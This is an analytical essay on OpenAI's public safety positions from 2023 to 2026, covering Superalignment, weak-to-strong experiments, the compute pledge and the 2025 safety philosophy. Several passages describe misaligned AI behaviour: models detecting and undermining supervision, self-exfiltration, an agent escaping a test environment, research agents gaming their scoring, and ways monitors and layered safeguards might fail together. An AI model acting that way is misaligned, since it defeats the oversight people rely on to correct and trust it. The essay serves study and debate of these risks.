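In November 2026, Altman and Brockman, two of the three people who wrote the 2023 post, said that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than surrender human control over the future, and that every leading developer should be willing to make the same commitment. This doesn't strictly contradict the 2023 post, because a person can want nobody to build something and doubt that anyone can prevent it. But the commitment would mean nothing if developers had no choice. OpenAI said it had paused training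 and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a test environment, at what it called a real competitive cost. Altman told the UN Security Council the same month that the company had slowed down on its own before and would do so again (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). One company's temporary pause is decent evidence against the idea that competition makes any slowdown impossible, but weak evidence that the whole world could stop for good.

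### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, eight days after the governance post, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a starker warning, the *Statement on AI Risk*. It said that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other risks on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Sutskever and three other senior people at OpenAI (Mira Murati, John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba) signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

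The signatories accepted the word "extinction", which neither of OpenAI's posts so far that year had used, but they did not agree on a probability or a remedy. Their 22-word statement covers extinction caused by an engineered virus as well as by a misaligned machine. Altman had criticized the March open letter calling for a six-month pause for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Fortune (2023) observed that the new statement had hardly more technical nuance.

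Some critics saw the warnings as marketing. The Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023) cited a column by Brian Merchant, who had argued that for somebody in Altman's position "apocalyptic doomsaying" about AI's power "serves your marketing strategy". Others said that talk of extinction drew attention away from misinformation and bias, which were already doing harm. Marketing could explain why Altman signed, but not why Hinton, who had given up a job at Google, also did.

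### On tour

Altman spent these weeks travelling the world to meet developers and heads of government. In *OpenAI's Altman embarks on global charm offensive with AI regulators*, MLex described the IAEA idea as part of his pitch, along with ten $100,000 grants for experiments that would let the public help set rules for AI. OpenAI had promised such experiments in its governance post and admitted that it did not know how to design the mechanism.

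Altman's tone varied with the question. In Paris on 26 May, an interviewer asked him what it would look like if AI went very wrong. "Pick your favorite sci-fi book," Altman said, adding that he thought none of them were right. He then listed disinformation, election interference and mass hacking, which are all things people do with AI. Asked later for the three main dangers, he said he could not name them precisely and that anyone who claimed certainty was "naive at best". An audience member published these answers (adnanelhb, 2023, *A conversation with OpenAI's CEO Sam Altman*). In Abu Dhabi in June, he said, "We face existential risk" (South China Morning Post, *OpenAI CEO suggests global agency like UN’s nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*). He may well have been honest about his uncertainty, but he did not explain how the existential risk would happen.

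Students protested outside Sam Altman's talk at University College London with signs telling OpenAI to give up on AGI. One organizer wanted no systems more powerful than GPT-4 until researchers had solved alignment. These critics considered the governance post far too weak because it let OpenAI keep building while governments worked out how to inspect the company. Kahn, who covered the protest for Fortune, wrote that following their advice might be "the most sensible thing", but that shared safety standards were better than none.

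Altman said the largest systems deserved at least as much care as nuclear material. He also described a change in his thinking, which Kahn (2023) reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman credits Elon Musk*. He used to imagine that OpenAI would build "this one, extremely capable system", which would be inherently very dangerous. Now he expected billions or trillions of copies of ever better tools, with superintelligence emerging partly from everything people discovered with them. He said this two days after publishing a plan to inspect superintelligence projects the way nuclear plants are inspected, and six weeks before OpenAI set up a team to align systems much smarter than humans.

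## What did the Superalignment announcement claim and promise, and what came of it?

In a May 2023 post on governance, OpenAI's leaders wrote two sentences about the technical problem of making a superintelligence safe. Six weeks later, on 5 July, Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever published *Introducing Superalignment*, a post devoted to that problem, which they aimed to solve within four years. Unlike the governance post, theirs was plainly about danger from the AI itself. They warned that superintelligence could lead to human extinction and admitted that OpenAI had no solution for controlling such a system and "preventing it from going rogue".

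### Why human supervision would fail

Leike and Sutskever argued in four steps:

1. Superintelligence could arrive this decade, although it seems far off now.
2. Current methods for aligning AI, such as RLHF, rely on people's ability to supervise it.
3. People won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves.
4. So current methods will not scale to superintelligence.

The claim about timing makes the problem urgent, but the rest of the argument doesn't depend on it. Even if superintelligence took fifty years to arrive, RLHF would still rely on raters who couldn't understand what they were rating.

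*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the team's main paper, gives the example of an AI that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably tell whether the code did what the user asked, whether the AI was answering questions about it honestly, or whether the code was safe to run.

The last step of the argument doesn't follow. A developer who can check only some of a model's work might still end up with a well-behaved model if what it learns from the checked work carries over to the rest, which machine-learning researchers call generalization. Leike and Sutskever acknowledged this possibility in a footnote, where they listed "favorable generalization properties during deployment" among the assumptions that might break down. Their argument shows that developers would be hoping for good generalization with no reliable way to check for it.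 That is alarming, but it doesn't show that RLHF is bound to fail. Five months later, the team wrote more cautiously that such techniques "may scale poorly to superhuman models without further work".

The footnote also named another assumption, that models can't "successfully detect and undermine supervision during training". If this assumption failed, the problem would arguably be worse than any in the main text. When people can't judge a hard task, they can at least fall back on easier ones, but a model that can detect supervision could behave perfectly on every task they can judge and differently on everything else.

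Leike and Sutskever didn't explain how a rogue system would kill everyone. Filan (2023) brought up the sentence about extinction in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a podcast interview published three weeks later. Leike answered that the most worrying threats from misalignment were systematic lying, deception and "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies itself out of its developer's computers. These are ways to lose control of an AI, but he didn't say what would happen next. He also said his team would only work out how to align one AI system to one set of human values. Other people would have to decide which values, and stop anyone from misusing an obedient AI.

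### Building an AI to do the research

Leike called the plan "somewhat crazy", because OpenAI wanted to "use AI to solve the problem that we are creating by building AI". His team would align a roughly human-level AI researcher, run it on a vast amount of computing power, and have it work out how to align something smarter. (OpenAI was still describing a version of this idea in 2025.)

Leike wanted his team to make the AI researcher trustworthy enough to use, since he was sure other people would make it clever. He expected AI to take over alignment work one kind of task at a time. He thought the field as a whole would automate running experiments fairly soon, so his team would concentrate on harder tasks, like deciding which experiments were worth running. If AI did 99% of the work, the same staff could do about a hundred times as much, and at 99.9% about a thousand times as much.

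To train such a system, the team needed a way to reward good research that people would struggle to judge. Scalable oversight was meant to provide one. In the simplest version, one AI writes code and another critiques it. People are bad at finding bugs, but they can usually recognize one once the critic points it out. The method relies on the idea that judging work is easier than producing it, which Leike thought was also true of alignment research.

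It also relies on the critic reporting the flaws it can detect. Leike described a way to test this. Researchers plant a subtle flaw in a good answer, train one copy of a model to tell the good version from the flawed one, and ask another copy to write a critique. They then compare how often each copy catches the flaw. If, for example, the trained copy picks out the flawed version 90% of the time but the critic mentions the flaw only 60% of the time, the model can detect many flaws that it doesn't report. Leike said a large gap of this kind would be "very worrying".

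Next, the team would search the trained model for bad behavior and its internals for signs of trouble. Researchers had to keep these checks separate from training, since a model trained to pass a lie detector may just get good at beating lie detectors. They can measure every artificial neuron in a model exactly, but the measurements are hard to interpret because a single neuron usually takes part in many concepts and each concept involves many neurons. Leike's group had already used GPT-4 to write explanations for every neuron in the much smaller GPT-2, and he admitted that the explanations generally weren't very good. He thought alignment might be solvable without studying models' internals, but said it would be crazy not to try.

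Finally, the team planned to deliberately train misaligned models to see whether the other checks caught them. Leike wanted a model that lied consistently in pursuit of something harmless, like running a Python command that does nothing. He compared this to hiring somebody to break into your building and shake your hand. The team would not train a model to escape, because it might become good at escaping.

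Leike gave Filan a rough timetable. By mid-2025 the team should know which techniques would work, by mid-2026 it should have mostly finished the automated researcher, and by mid-2027 it should have solved the problem. The timetable depended on AI being capable enough by then, and GPT-4 had turned out to be "just not very useful" for the job. Leike said that if the team missed its goal, it would have to tell the public.

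In another footnote, he and Sutskever wrote that solving the problem included giving evidence and arguments that convinced the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. This was a demanding standard, because outsiders would decide whether OpenAI had met it. It was also vague, since those outsiders often disagree with each other.

### Who checks the AI researcher?

An AI that can solve alignment has to be creative, good at planning, and an expert on how AI systems go wrong. Filan pointed out that this combination sounds dangerous. If the team could make such a system safe, it's unclear what would be left for the system to solve. If the team couldn't, the system might propose techniques that looked sound but gave it, or a related system, more power. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, Zvi Mowshowitz praised the announcement as a serious commitment but couldn't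 see how the plan made the hard parts of the problem easier rather than harder.

Leike replied that nobody had to align a superintelligence all at once. He didn't know how to do that and doubted that anyone did. He considered aligning the next generation of models a much easier problem, and argued that if people could manage it, so could an AI about as smart as they were. The first automated researcher would help align a slightly better version of itself, which would do the same for its successor, and so on up to superintelligence.

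This reply has some force, because at each step the overseer is only a little less capable than the system it oversees. But every step has to work, and if each had a 95% chance of success, a chain of ten would succeed about 60% of the time. Even that estimate is generous because it assumes that failures are independent, whereas a deceptive automated researcher that passed the checks would then help design the checks on its successor.

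Leike also thought the AI researcher wouldn't need long-term goals, which would make it less dangerous. People could give it small tasks, such as suggesting the next experiment after a paper, and combine the results. Filan objected that deciding what to do next is a large part of what makes alignment research hard, and requires some view of the whole project. Leike agreed, but said people could put the broader goals in the AI's instructions and judge each suggestion immediately, without training it to pursue a four-year plan. The result might be less capable, but an AI that works only for OpenAI's researchers doesn't have to compete with other companies' products.

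Filan's sharpest question was whether the critics could share the flaw that made the team distrust RLHF, which rewards answers that merely sound good. A critic that learns from human approval might produce critiques with the same problem. People might then use those critiques to train a better critic of the same kind, and the chain could drift away from the truth while people felt increasingly well informed. Leike called this a "really important, valid concern" and said the team would measure how often it happened, which was a reasonable research plan but did not yet resolve the concern.

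Another worry was that an AI good enough to do alignment research could also speed up the race to build more powerful AI. Leike argued that if alignment and capabilities research benefited equally, alignment would gain more, because it had far fewer people. As stated, this doesn't follow, because if everyone became ten times as productive, alignment would be as far behind as before. The argument works better if AI does nearly all the work in both fields, since progress would then depend mostly on computing power and hardly at all on the number of people. Leike described his strategy as trying to "turn compute into alignment", so the plan depended heavily on how much compute OpenAI would give the team.

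Leike considered a fast takeoff "reasonably likely", though Altman had said in January that he thought the world was heading for a slow one. To keep up with a fast takeoff, Leike wanted automated researchers that could do thousands of years' worth of work every week.

### The main experiment

In December 2023 the team published its main test of whether a weak overseer can train a much stronger system. Nobody had a superhuman model to test, so Burns and colleagues used a small model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superintelligence. The models were versions of GPT-4 in many sizes, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest.

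The researchers first trained a small model on a task using the correct answers. This weak supervisor then labeled new examples, getting some wrong. They trained a large model, the student, on those flawed labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on the correct answers to see how well it could do, and called that performance the ceiling.

Their measure, "performance gap recovered", is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

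performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the ceiling is 90%, and the student gets 75%. The student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so it has recovered half the gap and scores 0.5. A student no better than its supervisor scores 0, and one that reaches the ceiling scores 1.

It's a little surprising that students score above 0 at all, since the researchers were training them to copy the supervisor. With unlimited data, a student would learn to copy the mistakes too. The researchers hoped that a large model had already learned a lot about the task from its earlier training on text, so the labels would mostly specify which task to do. The results fit this idea fairly well, since larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them.

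| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even across very large gaps; often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding confident disagreement raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the smallest supervisors; sometimes above 40% when the models were close in size | Passing labels up through medium-sized models |
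| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, almost never above 20% | Training on the conversations first added roughly 10 to 20 points |

The researchers got their best language result with a small change to the training that rewarded the student for being confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. This worked very well when the gap between supervisor and student was large, but gave slightly worse results for smaller students.

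The last row of the table matters most for alignment because, of the three tasks, it was the closest to what an alignment team would have to do. In RLHF, developers train a "reward model" to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to score well with it. This task had the worst result. The researchers could raise it to 30–40% only by also stopping the training at the ideal moment, which they found by looking at the correct answers, and nobody would have those for a superintelligence.

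Of the paper's results, the one on chess comes closest to testing Leike's reply to his critics. The researchers used a small model to train a slightly larger one, which trained a larger one still, and so on up to the largest. For chess, this worked clearly better than having the small model train the largest directly. In early experiments, it helped only slightly with the language questions and not at all with the reward model. Burns and his colleagues concluded that this approach alone wouldn't be enough to align models much smarter than their supervisors.

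The researchers acknowledged other reasons for caution. A future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, because it will have read so much human writing, so it may copy human mistakes much more easily than the student models copied a small model's mistakes. The student models had also probably seen people doing similar tasks in their training text, whereas a superhuman model's most important abilities might not appear in any text, which could make them harder to draw out. As a partial check, the researchers had an old image classifier supervise a stronger vision model that had never seen any labels, and the stronger model still did much better than its supervisor. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them on real systems.

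The experiment also did not test deception. The student models had no incentive to withhold knowledge, so the results provide little evidence about a model that detects supervision and undermines it.

### What later researchers found

Later work has made some of these cautions more concrete. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) argued from a simplified mathematical model that a student can't outperform its supervisor without earlier training on unlabeled data, and supported this with tests on hundreds of partly trained language models. This fits the worry that the 2023 results depended on what the students had already learned. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025) warned that a strong model can inherit misalignment from its weak supervisor, but lacked the data to investigate how serious this would be.

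Leike, by then working with Anthropic, returned to the problem with Wen, Qiu and colleagues in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. They gave it to AI agents. This was in effect a small trial of the automated researcher he had proposed at OpenAI. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a set of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then spent five days proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results, and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

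Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' best method also recovered 94% of the gap on math problems and 47% on coding. On Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, the researchers saw no significant improvement. They had tried only one idea with a simple scoring method, so the result may reflect the limits of the trial more than those of the approach.

The agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a math problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor altogether. Another ran the code it was supposed to judge and read off the results. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries.

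Even the honest entries had a large advantage, because the agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and have each one scored against the correct answers. Nobody will have such a score when the question is whether a superintelligence is aligned. The study is good evidence that AI can do a lot of alignment research when success is easy to measure. Leike's plan also depends on AI doing this research when success is hard to measure, which Anthropic acknowledged is the case for most alignment problems.

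### Twenty percent of the compute

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to superintelligence alignment. Leike told Filan that this meant 20% of everything the company had in July 2023 plus everything it had ordered. He thought it might be more than all other investments in alignment combined. He also thought a much larger share would have made people doubt that OpenAI could keep its promise while still building frontier models.

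The pledge was less generous than "20% of OpenAI's compute", because it was a share of only the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and doubled its total every year, a constant 20 units reserved for alignment would have made up 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quoted a source who said the Superalignment team never learned how the company would calculate the 20%. The pledge could have meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or 1–2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

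About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never got close to the promised 20% of compute, however the promise was interpreted. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and teams could ask for more in between. The sources said that senior managers routinely turned down the Superalignment team's requests and that the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

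The sources were anonymous because some feared for their jobs and others feared losing shares in the company under exit agreements that barred former employees from criticizing it. Altman said he was embarrassed by that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. The sources' account matches what Leike said publicly.

The Superalignment team kept asking for more compute and being refused, and OpenAI gave outsiders no figures by which to judge its pledge. This weakens two possible defenses of the company. The first is that a slow start was to be expected, because the four years had barely begun and Leike had said in 2023 that his team still had to work out how to spend the compute wisely. The second is that OpenAI had pledged the compute to the problem, not to one team, and had said it expected many teams to contribute.

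### The end of the team

Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to fire Altman in November 2023. He soon said he regretted it, and Altman returned, but Sutskever never went back to work. According to Kahn's sources, he played no further part in the Superalignment team, which lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about compute. Most of the sources said the team's compute shortage got worse after this, but one disagreed and said it had been there from the start.

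Both leaders left OpenAI in May 2024. Fortune (2024) reported that Sutskever said he was confident the company would build safe AGI. Leike was more critical, writing on 17 May that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months, was sometimes "struggling for compute", and was finding it harder and harder to get crucial research done. He also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

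His complaint went beyond his own team's budget. Silicon Republic quoted him as saying that OpenAI should spend much more of its effort preparing for the next generations of models, including on security, monitoring and the effects of AI on society. He was concerned that the company wasn't on a trajectory to get these things right. Goldman (2024) reported his parting request that his colleagues act with "the gravitas appropriate for what you're doing".

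OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months and moved its roughly 25 members to other research groups. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, was more open to the change than most commentators, though he granted that critics had good reason to be skeptical. Leike had told Filan that working closely with OpenAI's other teams was useful because it showed whether his team's methods helped with real models. But researchers can work closely with other teams without losing their own, and a team with its own leaders is better placed to ask for compute.

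By late August, more of the team's researchers had left, including Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu (Fortune, 2024). Counting Leike and Sutskever, at least five of the weak-to-strong paper's twelve authors had left.

Altman and Brockman answered Leike on Saturday 18 May. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that they thanked him and wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy". They said safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, which would take rigorous testing and "a very tight feedback loop". In the text in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*, they wrote that there was "no proven playbook" for reaching AGI, but that "empirical understanding" could help.

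Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would put much more emphasis on testing the models it was building than on working out how to make future ones safe. That's a fair reading of the emphasis, but Altman and Brockman also promised to continue safety research "targeting different timescales". Leike's team had also worked with existing models. Its main paper was an experiment on them, but the team was trying to prepare for systems that OpenAI didn't have yet.

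Altman and Brockman did not address the complaint about compute. They wrote that OpenAI wasn't sure when it would reach its safety bar for releases, and that "it's ok if that pushes out release timelines", as quoted in *Sam and Greg's response to OpenAI Safety researcher claims*. Leike had described to Filan how hard such a delay could be in practice. He imagined a company holding back a model that was probably aligned and would earn a billion dollars a week, because a few experts were still worried. As the weeks passed, their tests would remain inconclusive and the pressure to release the model would grow. He thought the way to avoid this was to get very good at measuring how aligned a model is, which had been a large part of his team's job.

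## What did OpenAI say had changed in its thinking in March 2025?

In early March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* turned the preference for "empirical understanding" in Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike into a general approach to safety. OpenAI justified the approach by explaining that its view of AGI had changed. It wrote that it used to view AGI as a discontinuous moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now expected the first AGI to be just one in a series of increasingly useful systems.

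OpenAI reasoned that if AGI arrives in a single leap, today's systems can teach us little about it, and the main reason to handle them carefully is for practice. If AGI arrives in steps, the current system is the best evidence about the next one, and a company learns less by keeping it in the laboratory. It concluded that in the continuous view "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

OpenAI also used the distinction to explain its critics, writing that people who expected a leap had seen the release of ChatGPT as a setback for safety, while people who expected steps had seen a chance to learn. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. He argued that ChatGPT's main effects were to set off a rush of interest and spending on AI, bring OpenAI a great deal of capital, and help turn it into a product company. A person could regret all of that even if they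 expected perfectly smooth progress. Scott Alexander had made roughly this complaint in 2023.

### Was the change real?

OpenAI didn't say when it had changed its mind or what had persuaded it. If there was a change, most of it must have happened more than two years earlier. In January 2023, Altman predicted a gradual transition, and a month later he called the first AGI a point on a continuum. In December 2023, OpenAI opened its first Preparedness Framework by crediting its "practical experience with iterative deployment" for improvements in its safety work. Iterative deployment was therefore an old idea by March 2025, though Nolan (2025) presented it as new in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*.

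OpenAI hadn't entirely given up the idea of sudden change. In its December 2023 framework, it had warned that a model able to do AI research by itself "could set off an intelligence explosion". It returned to the subject in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025, about six weeks after announcing its continuous view. In the new version, one sign of "Critical" danger is a model that speeds up progress fivefold for several months, so that an advance like the one from o1 to o3 would take about four weeks instead of twenty. OpenAI warned that its oversight practices might not keep up and that people could lose control of the system.

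Progress at that speed could still be continuous in the forecasters' sense, but it would leave very little time to learn from each system. *How we think about safety and alignment* doesn't discuss AI speeding up AI research, though Altman had warned in February 2023 that the final stages would probably go quickly. In a later essay on OpenAI's site, someone at the company went further, predicting "capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" over the next few years and calling for "extreme caution".

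OpenAI's view of AGI in March 2025 was mostly old, but the company now relied on it more heavily. In 2023, Altman had argued for gradual release while also warning about acceleration. In 2025, OpenAI treated the continuity of AGI development as a reason to think that earlier caution had come from a mistaken view.

Harlan Stewart, the MIRI writer who objected to OpenAI's use of "continuous", suspected that public relations explained the confusion. In his view, OpenAI often made decisions that were dangerously misguided under its own earlier standards, so it needed to have changed its mind about something. He thought the result was doublespeak that described the transition as gradual and manageable, but also as transforming the whole world within a few years.

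OpenAI wrote that the world after AGI would probably differ from today's more than today's differs from the 1500s. But it said only that the transformation would *start* within a few years and gave no end date, so Stewart's charge goes a little further than the text. His more basic complaint holds up, because OpenAI gave no rate of progress and no evidence for its new view, which makes it hard to tell which of the company's beliefs were new.

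### The GPT-2 example

OpenAI's main example of its old thinking was GPT-2, a language model it announced in February 2019. GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs but often produced gibberish if asked for more. OpenAI worried about malicious uses, so it held back the full model and gave a few news outlets limited access to a demo. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. Nolan recalled that many academic researchers had called OpenAI's fears overblown and some people had suspected a publicity stunt.

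In March 2025, OpenAI described its handling of the GPT-2 release as the kind of caution that follows from expecting AGI to arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had been directly involved in the release, disagreed. He had left OpenAI in October 2024, when the company was also disbanding the AGI Readiness team he led (Fortune, 2024). In a thread that Mowshowitz reprinted in *AI 106 not so fast*, Brundage said most of OpenAI's post was good but this part "rewrites the history of GPT-2 in a concerning way".

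According to Brundage, none of OpenAI's caution about the model depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous. OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared lessons at each stage, which is very close to what it now calls iterative deployment. If he is right, the release OpenAI used as an example of its abandoned approach was an early case of iterative deployment.

He also asked what evidence available in 2019 showed that the caution was excessive. He conceded that an immediate full release would probably have been fine, but OpenAI couldn't have known that beforehand, so its caution wasn't a mistake. Mowshowitz added that critics had wanted OpenAI to let anyone download the full model right away. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't recall copies that others have downloaded. Waiting a few months let OpenAI keep the ability to switch the model off,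 with little downside.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director when GPT-2 came out, looked back on the episode in 2024 in remarks quoted by Simon Willison. He warned that the timing, scale and severity of imagined risks are hard to predict, which is "a big problem" for anyone who uses them to justify policy in the present. This supports OpenAI's general point that people can be cautious too early, but not the claim that a belief in sudden AGI caused the caution over GPT-2. Brundage's testimony against that claim is only one insider's, but OpenAI offered nothing to rebut it. Even if some of his colleagues did see GPT-2 as a rehearsal, a company can rehearse for dangerous models without expecting them to arrive suddenly.

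OpenAI has since edited the passage. The version Mowshowitz quoted described "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power" and said OpenAI "didn't release" GPT-2. The current version has "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" and says OpenAI "initially didn't release" it. Nolan quoted the new wording about caution on 7 March, so OpenAI made at least that change within days of publishing the page.

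The word "initially" corrects a factual error, since OpenAI did eventually release GPT-2. OpenAI also replaced "disproportionate", which means that the caution was excessive, with "outsized", which could just mean that there was a lot of it. It added that "safety lessons" come from such caution, which makes the caution sound more worthwhile. These edits answer part of Brundage's complaint, and he had singled out the word "disproportionate", but OpenAI didn't say why it made them, and it tidied unrelated phrases too. OpenAI kept the claim he objected to most, that it handled GPT-2 this way because of a discontinuous view of AGI.

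### Three kinds of failure

OpenAI sorted the things that could go wrong into three categories:

- **Human misuse:** people use AI to break laws or violate democratic values, for example through censorship, surveillance, propaganda or scams, or to cause harm on a new scale.
- **Misaligned AI:** a system might cause unintended harm while working for its user, influence people to do things they otherwise wouldn't, or "undermine human control".
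- **Societal disruption:** rapid change increases inequality and social tension, shifts a society's values, or lets authoritarian regimes pull ahead of democratic ones.

OpenAI mentioned the worst outcome in a single sentence about all three risks. It wrote that they range from "already present to speculative", and in severity from harm to one person, through "painful setbacks for humanity", to "irrecoverable loss of human thriving".

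The word "extinction" doesn't appear in the March 2025 text. "Irrecoverable loss of human thriving" would include extinction, but also a future in which people survive and permanently lose control of their lives. That is close to the usual meaning of existential risk, so OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the possibility it raised in July 2023, though it had made it much easier to miss. Leike and Sutskever had named superintelligence as the possible cause of extinction, whereas a reader of the 2025 text has to infer that a misaligned AI might be one cause of something irrecoverable, along with scams and inequality. The word "superintelligence" appears only once, in a passage about research methods.

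Mowshowitz was glad to see the phrase but wished OpenAI had used a blunter one, such as "extinction". The word "irrecoverable" also creates a difficulty for the rest of the argument, because a company can learn from a setback and do better next time only if it can recover from it.

OpenAI said it was cautious about assuming "alignment by default", the idea that ordinary training will produce well-behaved systems without special effort. It also said that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. This qualifies the claim that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI didn't explain how it would know when to stop relying on those lessons.

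Mowshowitz thought the document was very good overall, but his most important disagreement on the details was about the three categories. He granted that they technically cover everything: a person does something bad on purpose, an AI does something bad that nobody intended, or neither happens and things go badly anyway. But he thought the examples left out most of what worried him.

Under misuse, for instance, OpenAI referred to laws and democratic values, though illegality and harm to democracy are not the main problems with using AI to build a new virus. Its first example of misalignment is an AI acting "on behalf of its user", but a badly misaligned system might not be working for any user. This criticism is slightly unfair because, as Mowshowitz acknowledged, the same list includes undermining human control.

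Mowshowitz's objection to the third category, societal disruption, is harder to answer. OpenAI's examples are all about which people come out ahead. He was more worried that people in general would lose out to AI, without any misuse or misalignment. Suppose an AI makes better investment decisions than a company's managers. The company lets it decide, and competitors have to do the same or lose money. Later the AIs also choose suppliers, hire staff and negotiate contracts. Each AI does what its owner wants, and each decision to rely on it makes sense, but after enough such decisions, people may be unable to take back control. Mowshowitz wanted OpenAI to list this gradual loss of control as a separate risk, or at least to highlight it. OpenAI had made human control one of its principles, but its description of societal disruption doesn't mention losing it.

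### Five principles

OpenAI then set out five principles that it said currently guided its work.

| Principle | What OpenAI said it would do | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Embracing uncertainty | Test models during training and after release, and begin work on safeguards before a risk has fully developed | What result would make it stop |
| Defense in depth | Stack safeguards so that an incident happens only if all of them fail | How likely they are to fail together |
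| Methods that scale | Look for alignment methods that improve as models become more capable, and explore spending computing power on alignment | How much computing power, and whether the methods will work on superintelligence |
| Human control | Publish rules for its models' behavior, invite public input, and design ways to monitor, contain and deactivate autonomous systems | Whether these would work on a system far more capable than people |
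| Community effort | Publish safety research, share tests, fund outside work and support government institutes | What it would do if competitors didn't follow |

These mostly commit OpenAI to a kind of work rather than a result. The third row shows the clearest contrast with the 2023 Superalignment announcement, in which OpenAI named a share of its computing power and a deadline.

The first principle is to learn from deployment "rather than just theoretical principles". Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from mathematical proofs of safety, and found it strange to rely less on a useful tool. But the word "just" suggests that OpenAI still saw a role for theory, and it hoped that future AI would make formal verification, mathematical proof that a system meets its specification, practical on a larger scale.

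OpenAI also said that if a model's risks became unacceptable even given its benefits, it might test the model in secure settings, limit it to trusted users, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself. Most readers would take this to be about misuse, such as keeping a powerful biology model away from terrorists. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's essay pointed out that it could also cover a model that is scheming against its developers. On that reading, OpenAI reserved the right to keep running such a model under security restrictions and use it for work, perhaps including alignment research. The passage allows this reading, though OpenAI didn't say it had this case in mind. OpenAI also didn't list deleting the model or halting development as options.

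Layered safeguards are standard in aviation and nuclear power. If a dangerous action has a one in ten chance of getting past each of four safeguards, and the safeguards fail independently, it gets past all four only once in 10,000 attempts. Mowshowitz doubted that they would fail independently, because deceiving safety tests and evading monitors take similar skills, so a model clever enough to do one can probably do the other. If the safeguards always failed together, the chance would still be one in ten. He suggested counting the extra layers as at most one additional chance to catch a failure, which in this example would mean one in a hundred. He thought layers would work better against misuse and accidental failures, where nothing is trying to defeat all of them at once.

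The third principle matters most for superintelligence. OpenAI believed that "increased intelligence can be harnessed to align superintelligence", but admitted that this was "not yet proven". Leike and Sutskever's plan for an automated researcher rested on the same unproven belief, which OpenAI evidently still held after their team was gone. As evidence, OpenAI cited AI-written critiques that helped people notice flaws, the use of GPT-4 in content moderation, and o1, whose reasoning had helped improve its own alignment.

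Stewart replied that the research on critiques dated from June 2022, a year before OpenAI announced that its existing techniques would not scale to superintelligence. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI proposed AI assistance in 2023 as the remedy for the techniques it expected to fail. But none of OpenAI's examples involved a system that people couldn't check.

Stewart also objected that OpenAI might build an AI that could cause a global catastrophe before it builds one that can solve alignment. OpenAI has to increase capabilities to get an AI that can solve alignment, and nobody knows how capable an AI must be to do either, or which level it will reach first. If the dangerous level comes first, he wrote, the strategy is lethal.

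Under the fourth principle, OpenAI said people must be able to intervene even when AI systems can replicate themselves, work together and change their own objectives. This scenario is more alarming than any of OpenAI's examples of misalignment. It proposed remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes. Stewart approved of these but pointed out that a sufficiently capable superintelligence could probably get around them, as Altman had argued in 2015. Mowshowitz doubted that people would want to keep these safeguards in place. If a person who approves an AI's actions slows it down without improving the results, companies will have a strong incentive to remove that person.

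### Who has to prove what

Brundage worried less about the history of GPT-2 than about the lesson OpenAI might draw from it. He thought the passage treated concerns as alarmist and implied that a company needs "overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before it acts on them, and should otherwise keep releasing models. He called this "a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI systems". OpenAI did face pressure to release models. Sources told Fortune that its staff had nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch.

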